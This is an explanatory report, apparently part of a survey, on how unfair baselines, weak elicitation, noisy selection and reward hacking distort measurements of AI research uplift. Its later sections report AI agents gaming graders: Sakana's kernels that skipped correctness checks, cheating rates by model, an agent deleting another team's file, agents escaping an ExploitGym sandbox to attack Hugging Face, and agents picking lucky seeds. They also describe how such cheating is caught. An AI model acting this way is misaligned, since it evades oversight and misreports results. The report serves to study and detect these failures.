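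Dodge and colleagues point out that when two methods have unequal tuning budgets, a win for the one with the smaller budget still stands, because more tuning would only help it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason. Readers need the budgets to know which case applies, but of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference on language processing, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

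### New optimizers and an untuned AdamW

An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's weights at each training step. The standard one for language models is AdamW. Papers on newer optimizers have commonly claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and one claimed 3 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers had compared their optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of those claimed for the newer optimizers.

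Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it clearly lowered the model's loss (its prediction error), and went on until no change helped. They did this for models of up to about 500 million parameters and used the pattern to choose settings for 1.2 billion. They measured speedup in training data:

speedup = D_AdamW / D_new

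D_new is the amount of data the new optimizer used, and D_AdamW is the amount AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The largest speedups were on the smallest models, with 130 million parameters, and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that larger size, models trained with the new optimizers also did no better on practical tests. The average score on ten standard benchmarks was 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, one of the fastest new optimizers. Muon also needs up to about 10% more computation per step in a good implementation, which could offset most of a 1.1-fold reduction in data.

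The inventors of the optimizer Soap tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This supports the explanation that tuning caused the inflated claims. Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either, because the best value for weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion.

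It is less certain that the gains vanish in large models. Wen and colleagues predict from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they tested no models above 1.2 billion. The best optimizers' speedups also grew when models of a given size were trained on more data. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

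The same problem arises when the new method is an AI agent. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* is a small open program in which a language model edits the code that trains a much smaller one. Each version of the code trains the small model for five minutes, and the agent keeps the changes that improve the score. The score, in bits per byte, measures how poorly the small model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

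*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on this task. Each method started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991, and ran with three different seeds, with 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor for each run. Eight of the methods could only choose values for 14 settings, such as the model's depth, batch size and learning rates. A script picked out these settings from the code, and people set the allowed ranges.

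Four of the eight methods were classical. One was random search, and the other three learn from earlier trials. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) compares the settings of good and bad trials and picks new settings that resemble the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards better results. SMAC predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Three others use a language model to choose the settings: two versions of a system called LLAMBO, and a restricted form of Karpathy's agent. The eighth, a hybrid called Centaur, runs CMA-ES but lets a language model override its choice on 30% of trials, after giving the model what CMA-ES has learned so far.

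The ninth method was Karpathy's agent in its usual form, free to rewrite anything in the training file. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Ferreira and colleagues also ran the code-editing agent and the hybrid with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned default | about 0.991 | |
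| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| LLAMBO, OptunaHub version, Qwen | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, original version, Qwen | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
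| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Hybrid, Qwen | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Hybrid, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent improved on the default by 0.0140. TPE, which has no knowledge of language models, improved on it by 0.0142. The difference is far smaller than the variation between seeds, so they effectively tied. The agent's gain mostly shows how much room for improvement the default had left, though it would look like a success for automated research if the default were the only comparison. Random search was also a weak baseline here, because more than half of its trials ran out of memory.

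The hybrid's results suggest that the language model did contribute something. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. But how often the model intervened mattered at least as much as how capable it was. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744 when it controlled 10% of trials, nearly as good as Opus 4.6 with 30%. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse, at 0.9902, when it controlled 80%. Ferreira and colleagues varied this share only for the two Qwen models, so Opus 4.6 might do better with a different share.

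The 24 hours cover only the time spent training the small model. The language model's own running time and cost don't count, which favours the agents. Other choices held the agents back. The code-editing agent had no tools, so it couldn't look anything up or test code before using a trial on it. It also had to return the whole training file in a single reply. It was allowed to make large changes to the code, but these conditions made them hard to get right.

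### The same code with newer models

The closest thing to a rerun with late-2026 models is *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which kept Karpathy's training code but changed the goal. A method had to reduce one of nine quantities, such as the number of parameters, memory or training time, while keeping the score below 1.05, instead of lowering the score itself. Six agent systems running Claude Opus 5 competed against TPE, with up to 100 experiments per goal.

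This time TPE came last on all nine goals. It cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the agents cut it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. TPE cut peak training memory from 44 gibibytes to 5.9, and every agent system got below 1.6. The agents could make changes that TPE's list of settings didn't include, such as storing one layer and using it eight times.

TPE's tie with the agent in the earlier study therefore doesn't extend to every research goal. It isn't clear how much of the change comes from better models and how much from goals that reward redesigning the program, because both changed at the same time. Some of the agents' gains also depended on the ten-minute training runs used in the search. One program needed 43% less data than the original to reach the same score after half an hour of training. After an hour the original was ahead, because the new program's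 learning rate had fallen to its minimum too early.

Even on Karpathy's original goal, a better search may score well below 0.977. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports that Karpathy's simple loop levelled off at about 0.9767 after 255 runs, while a more elaborate system, LDM, reached 0.934 by changing the program. Both used the same type of processor and had five minutes per run. The starting score was 1.007, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Ferreira and colleagues. The comparison also comes from LDM's developers, who had an incentive to tune LDM more carefully than the loop.

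In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) argues that agents do more than adjust settings. Agents using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the other settings explained 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

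But Li started that count after fixing the last of several bugs, when the agents had already completed more than 7,000 experiments, while random search started from nothing. The 94% shows that architecture mattered, not that the agents chose it well. The best random designs used the same video-processing component as the agents' best designs.

### Head starts and short budgets

A method can also get a head start from settings that somebody else chose. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested a language-model advisor on eight tabular datasets. After one trial, its accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search, but the system had not yet called the language model. The first trial used a fixed default that people had chosen.

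When random search was given the same default, the advisor led by 0.2 percentage points after two trials. That lead disappeared after five trials, and after twelve the advisor was 0.37 points behind. Over those twelve trials, the model's own suggestions added 0.4 points on the data used for tuning and nothing on held-out data. The main experiment used a small model, Claude Haiku, and tabular data, which gives a model less room to apply knowledge of neural networks.

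That knowledge can matter a lot when there are very few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 machine-learning tasks. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting settings, and 1 meant matching the reference result from the original paper or code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, while random search got −0.03 and TPE got −0.11.

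The scoring made the classical methods look worse than they were, because it used the last of the five trials instead of the best. Scored that way, random search is the same as trying one random configuration. In Optuna, a widely used tuning program, TPE picks its first ten trials at random by default, so with only five it may not have started using earlier results to choose new trials. Still, researchers may be able to run only a few trials when each one is a large training run. An agent that makes good first guesses could be more useful there than in experiments with hundreds of five-minute trials.

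Whether tuning counts as uplift also depends on what people would have done without AI. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that tried to improve 20 published baselines from scientific machine learning. At least one agent improved every baseline, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved them by 10.4% on average. The agents mostly tuned learning rates, enlarged models and swapped in other standard components. A classical search might have found many of the same gains. But if the scientists would otherwise have left their models alone, the agents still improved them. Comparing agents with a tuned baseline is therefore right for judging how well they search, but it could hide uplift.

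### When the agent gets too little

Elicitation is the effort put into tools, prompts and budget so that an AI system shows what it can do. Too little elicitation makes measured uplift too low, just as an untuned baseline makes it too high. Suppose a researcher needs ten hours to do a task by hand but only one hour to check an agent's successful attempt, and failed attempts take none of her time. If a tight token limit lets the agent finish one task in five, she averages 8.2 hours per task, a speedup of 1.2. If raising the limit lets it finish three in five, her average falls to 4.6 hours and the speedup is 2.2.

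Token limits can greatly affect benchmark scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens on tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Scores on several tests kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores with high token limits, so a fixed limit can hide more of a model's ability as models improve. In some runs, the models learned whether each answer was correct before trying again, feedback that is seldom available in real research.

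A bigger budget doesn't always fix the problem. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 runs hit a limit of five million tokens. Repeating them without the limit improved some agents' results substantially, but most agents had other weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two open-ended research projects, and the agents left more than half of their model credits unspent despite encouragement to use them. To check whether their setup was at fault, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding tools, and saw nearly all the same failures.

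The tools around a model can suit one model and not another. Chen and colleagues compared six agent systems, and one of them, AutoScientists, came first with Claude Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra. It used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 85 with Opus 5. Another system, GEAR, used all 100 with GPT-6 Astra and came first. Testing GPT-6 Astra only with AutoScientists would have led to badly underestimating it.

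Results from older models also go out of date quickly. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which language models write kernels, functions that a statistical model uses to measure how similar two data points are. Its developers replaced a group of weaker models with GPT-6 Astra and kept everything else the same, including the tuning budget. The system then matched the best tuned baseline after one run instead of about eight. But the old setup still limited GPT-6 Astra. In two of three series of runs on a chemistry benchmark, it submitted programs in only half of the runs because it kept proposing more adjustable settings than the tuner allowed.

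### What an equal budget has to count

| Resource | What to include | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Failed runs and everything tried before the official start | Li's agents had run over 7,000 earlier experiments |
| Computing power | Running the language model as well as training | Ferreira and colleagues counted only training time |
| Tokens | Input, output, reasoning and cached text | Higher limits raised scores in the tests of McFadyen and colleagues |
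| Human hours | Work on prompts, tools and search ranges, for every method | People set the ranges for the 14 *autoresearch* settings |
| Expert hints | Good defaults and advice in prompts | The advisor that Rodrigues and colleagues tested started from a good default |

Token counts depend on whether they include cached input, which is text the model has already processed. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) includes it in the 100 million tokens it gives each agent per task. An evaluator who leaves it out could report a much smaller number for the same run. Better agent setups also tend to use more tokens. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), ranking the setups by average score on a set of puzzle games gives the same order as ranking them by tokens used. The extra tokens may have caused the better scores, but the reverse is also possible, because agents that get further in a game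 have more to do.

No experiment can make every resource equal, because TPE uses no tokens and an agent may need few trials. Researchers can instead give each method the same amount of money. If a day of training costs $70 and the agent's tokens cost another $70, TPE should get two days of training. Researchers can also report scores across a range of budgets, as Dodge and colleagues and McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see at which budgets the winner changes.

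Past experience is harder to count in a tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues note that people search a familiar method's settings more efficiently because others have already learned which values work. A language model's training data includes reports of many of those experiments, so its first suggestion draws on thousands of trials that its budget doesn't include. This gives it a head start in a comparison of search methods, but a measurement of uplift should count that advantage as part of the AI's contribution, as long as the researchers working without AI can also read the papers.

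## Overfitting and gaming the benchmark

A comparison with a strong baseline and equal tuning can still show progress that doesn't exist. AI research agents, like architecture searches, try many candidates and keep whichever scores best. A candidate may score well by luck, by exploiting a fault in the grading program, or because it brings a real gain that is specific to the data, model or hardware used in the test. Fresh test data of the same kind exposes luck, but it doesn't correct for a faulty grader or show whether a gain would survive in a larger model.

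### Choosing on noisy scores

Suppose an agent tries many candidate changes to a training program. Let q be a candidate's true quality relative to the average candidate, with variance t² across candidates. The measured score is m = q + e, where e is noise that has mean zero and variance s² and is unrelated to q. The noise comes from random choices in each training run and from the limited number of test examples.

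The measured scores have variance t² + s². The covariance of q and m is t², because the noise is unrelated to q. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of q from m is m multiplied by their covariance and divided by the variance of m:

E[q | m] = t² / (t² + s²) × m

On average, only the fraction t²/(t² + s²) of a measured advantage is real. If the candidates are independent, the same fraction applies to the top-scoring one, because the other scores give no information about its quality. Picking the highest score tends to select a large m, and so a large overstatement.

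Suppose an agent tries 100 changes whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point (t = 1). On average, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

| Noise (s), in points | Share of the advantage that is real | Winner's measured advantage | Winner's true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
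| 2 | 20% | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The reported gain is largest on the noisiest test, where the real gain is smallest. If none of the changes had any effect (t = 0), the winning change would still appear to be ahead by 2.5 times s.

Researchers can estimate the real share by scoring every candidate twice, because the correlation between the two sets of scores is also t²/(t² + s²). Yang and colleagues' two rankings of 32 networks had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 if the scores are normally distributed. If the noise was similar among their 214 random networks, about 0.36 points of the best network's 0.53-point lead over the average was real. Even 0.36 may be too high, because both training runs used the same test images, and a network that happened to suit those images would have scored well twice.

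#### An honest score for a bad choice

Scoring the winning method again on data that wasn't used to choose it removes the inflation from the reported score, but doesn't undo a bad choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010) described both problems in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They showed that tuning can overfit the score used to compare settings, just as training can overfit the training data. The resulting loss in performance was often about as large as the differences between competing learning algorithms. They also found that some common ways of testing a tuned method gave it too high a score, because the tuning had already used some of the test data. They recommended treating tuning as part of the method and repeating it from the start for each split of the data, without using that split's test portion.

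*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often a search moves to settings that have a better validation score but do worse on new data than settings it had already tried. The paper reanalysed a large body of existing tuning experiments and found that this "overtuning" was common but usually mild. In about 10% of cases, however, the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. The risk was greatest with small datasets. The agent designs that won by luck on 30 AIME questions fit this pattern.

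A whole field can also overfit to one benchmark. NAS teams developed their methods on CIFAR-10 for years and published the versions that did well there, so some selection happened before any single paper's experiments began. CNAS did not repeat its CIFAR-10 gain on Yang and colleagues' other datasets, which fits this explanation but could reflect luck, specialization to CIFAR-10, or both. Testing on new photographs of the kind in CIFAR-10 would check only for luck, whereas testing on a different dataset also checks whether the method's settings carry over.

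Noise can hide progress too. Suppose a change raises the true score by 0.5 points, and an agent compares one score from before the change with one from after it, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the agent will see a drop and discard the improvement about 36% of the time. More repeat runs would help the agent keep some of these improvements, but each one uses computing power that could have gone to testing another idea.

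### Old benchmarks and new test data

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) provides the best evidence that reusing a benchmark does less harm than one might fear. Researchers had spent years comparing models on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

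Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on new test images for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on new ones for CIFAR-10. But the models' rankings mostly stayed the same, and a gain on the old images usually came with a larger gain on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

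The formula above helps explain why the rankings survived. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the random choice of images shifts a model's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, while the models in the study differed by many points. With t = 5 and s = 0.2, 99.8% of a measured advantage is real. Networks from a narrow NAS search space differ by only about 0.2 points, so noise of the same size accounts for half of the winner's lead. An old benchmark can therefore rank successive generations of models correctly but be nearly useless for choosing between models of similar accuracy.

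This is only partly reassuring for measurements of uplift. It supports using a fixed test to decide which of two very different AI systems is better. But an uplift figure also depends on the size of the gain, and absolute scores changed a great deal on the new images. The models in the study also came from human researchers, who could try only so many ideas a year, while an agent may see the test score after each of several hundred attempts in one week.

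### Exploiting the grader

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Unlike a lucky score, a successful hack usually works again on a rerun, so averaging over more seeds doesn't remove its effect.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write GPU kernels and improve them over many generations. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports the company's original claim, which compared its kernels with ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

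Some of the kernels turned out to be bogus. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined them and noticed that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let a number of kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this, said that the system could find other exploits, and apologized. It strengthened the evaluation and began revising its results. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report, gives Ha's preliminary new estimate as "closer to the 10% to 100% level". If that means 10% to 100% faster, the kernels ran 1.1 to 2 times as fast as the original code, so the top of the claimed range fell from 100 times to 2 times.

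Some gain may have remained after the correction, and a doubling of speed would be valuable. The exploit made the headline figure worthless as a measure of how well language models write kernels, but it didn't show that they can't write good ones.

#### How often agents cheat

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each scenario five times per model, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

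| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each model was run five times on each of 25 scenarios, for a total of 125 runs, so 0.8% is about one run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

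These rates can't be used to correct scores on research benchmarks. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but it also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That kind of misconduct may not arise when an agent tunes a training program in a closed environment. Agents may also cheat more on research tasks, where they can often see the score and try again many times.

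Even rare cheating can determine the result when an agent makes many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating and that a successful cheat always gets the top score. After 100 attempts, the chance that the best one is a cheat is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At a cheating rate of 4.1%, it is over 98%. Rare cheating can also inflate an average. If honest attempts speed up some code 1.5-fold, and the other 4% of attempts fake a 50-fold speedup, the average reported speedup is about 3.4-fold.

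#### Catching it

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that evaluators usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating on benchmarks, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in a set of terminal and coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives reliable counts for the planted loopholes, but agents may be more or less inclined to use them than the accidental flaws in a real grader.

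The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every successful cheat that its own monitoring tool reported, which guards against false alarms but not missed cases.

False alarms hide real uplift. NIST defines "solution contamination" as an agent's use of information that goes beyond what the evaluators intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting they are imitating. A researcher who needs a faster training method is free to look up published code, and so is an agent helping her. The same search would spoil a test of whether the agent can invent the method. An evaluator who disqualifies every such run will get a clean measure of invention but will underestimate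 how much time the agent saves.

Keeping the grader out of reach can also fail. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

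### AIDE² and private grading

A more promising defence is to let an agent see one score while it works and to judge it by another. Weco AI, a company that sells AI research agents, built this into AIDE², a system that improves its own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results. All five authors work for Weco, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

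AIDE² leaves the language model alone and rewrites the harness, the code around the model that decides what to try next, what to remember and which result to submit. It has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits the code for a task, sees a public score after each attempt, and stops when it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then picks one solution to submit. A private test on held-out data scores that solution, and the agent's grade is its average private score across all the tasks:

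g(a) = (1/T) × Σ private score of agent a's solution to task t

where T is the number of tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The rewrite replaces it only if its grade is higher. Because the budget for each task stays the same, a version can't win just by spending more.

The tasks came from machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimization problems, and designing harnesses for other agents. The inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, and the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7. The starting version, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down form of the AIDE agent that Gideoni and colleagues had tested on Kaggle competitions.

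In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more runs of the whole procedure, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

#### What the private grade caught

About a quarter of the rewrites that were graded but rejected had beaten the current best version on the public score, so a system that relied only on that score would have accepted them. This fraction directly measures how often the public score is misleading, although some of these rewrites may have been real improvements with an unlucky private grade. Several rejected rewrites fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, which Srikanth and colleagues consider small compared with the variation between runs.

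The private grades are also subject to selection. The outer agent saw the private grades of all earlier versions, and the final version's 0.778 is the highest of up to 100 noisy grades, so it probably overstates that version's quality. The agent's code could also affect how its work was scored. One task's scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final version, AIDE₈₅, includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, but the patch may have raised the grade without making the agent any better at research.

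#### Four benchmarks outside the loop

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to select them. ALE-Bench consists of optimization contest problems, MLE-Bench of Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench of the 18 research tasks that Zou and colleagues used. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agents improved the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of task the loop had never included. The table gives each score with its standard error. Higher scores are better, and the number in each agent's name is the step at which it appeared.

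| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The improvement over AIDE₀ is real, since it appears on all four benchmarks and is several times the standard error on three of them. The comparison with Weco's engineers is less impressive. AIDE₈₅ is far ahead of AIDE-human on ALE-Bench, but so is AIDE₄₇, and AIDE-human did no better there than the stripped-down AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the leads over AIDE-human are no larger than about the standard error. The weather result comes from one task and three runs, although both improved agents found nearly the same solution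 every time.

In Zou and colleagues' experiments on FML-Bench, Autoresearch, a very simple agent, averaged 19.2% with the same model and the same number of attempts. So seven rounds of self-improvement brought a weak agent roughly level with it on research code.

Part of AIDE₀'s weakness was easy to fix. It put the full history of earlier attempts into its prompts, which grew until some runs hit the model's limit and stopped. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary instead, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of runs on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. It also switches between five general strategies, while AIDE₀ always built on the best solution so far.

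These changes helped other models too, but by different amounts. On ALE-Bench with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE₈₅, while the much stronger Fable 5 scored 1796 with AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5. The gain from a new harness measured with a weak model may therefore shrink with a stronger one.

#### Kernel speedups in real training

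To check for reward hacking, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up GPU kernels, another task outside the loop. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured the speedup again. They counted a kernel as a reward hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast by itself but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

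By this measure, the rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for AIDE-human. The fall is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for a lower rate, but the test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and network. The three rates for AIDE₀, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ correspond to 21, 15 and 12 combinations, so AIDE₈₅'s lead over AIDE-human is only three combinations.

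The definition is also broad enough to include both kernels that exploit the timing test and legitimate ones that happen to suit the isolated test better than real training. The rate would also fall if an agent found fewer speedups above 1.02. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is an instruction in AIDE₈₅'s code-writing prompts to prefer general solutions, given along with a warning that hidden data will decide the model's score.

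About a third of AIDE₈₅'s results still failed the check, so even for the best of these agents, reporting the isolated speedups as savings in training time would overstate the savings.

#### Is a better agent a better improver?

Forecasts of runaway progress depend on whether an improved agent is also better at making further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with AIDE-human in the same role. Both started by improving AIDE₄₇, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

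The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE₄₇ reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, which would be a large gain in speed if it held up. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each had three runs, which varied widely, and more runs would have cost too much. The result is consistent with either no acceleration or a substantial one, so it shouldn't change a forecast much.

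### Gains that hold only on the test setup

An agent can find a real, repeatable gain without cheating, and the gain may still depend on the setup in which the agent found it. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the work. If a company wants faster code for one model on one type of chip, a gain that works only there is what it needs, and counting it as overfitting would understate the uplift. If the company wants a method for its next, larger model, only the part of the gain that carries over should count.

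An experiment by Anthropic in April 2026 shows how much can be lost on the way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

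PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_strong − A_weak)

A is the accuracy of the strong model (the student) after training with the method being tested, A_weak is the accuracy of the weak teacher, and A_strong is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Both models were small and openly available. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

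Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their best method reached 0.97. The comparison is uneven because the researchers worked only with existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. People also helped the agents by giving each one a different starting direction. Without that help, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

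#### How much was luck or gaming

The 0.97 comes from held-out test data, but the agents could submit predictions for that data as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. In effect, they used the test set to choose their methods, so the selection bias derived above applies. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the agents repeatedly picked favourable random seeds, and list this as one form of reward hacking. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents spent their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

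The agents also found shortcuts in the mathematics and coding datasets that let them predict the right answers without learning anything from the weak teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the company detected and disqualified the entries that used these shortcuts. Anthropic had already put considerable effort into making the datasets hard to game.

Tests on other data suggest that luck and gaming explain little of the main result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the two strongest methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there.

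#### The production test

The gain did not clearly carry over to a production-scale model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the held-out score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78 on the original task. It therefore isn't clear that anyone has tried the 0.97 method at that scale.

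The gain may have failed to transfer partly because the researchers put in too little effort. The method needs the larger model's judgement of which reply is better, and they had tried only one simple way of getting it, without letting the model reason first. They suspect that a better approach would have produced a stronger signal. The gain didn't transfer automatically in their single trial, but it might have with a few more weeks of work.

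Methods invented by people can also fail to transfer. People invented the new optimizers whose advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. A fair uplift figure would therefore require testing the best ideas from both people and agents on the larger model. In the April experiment, only a method from the agents was tested this way. Anthropic also acknowledges that people wrote the scoring rules and chose the problem, partly because it was easy to score.

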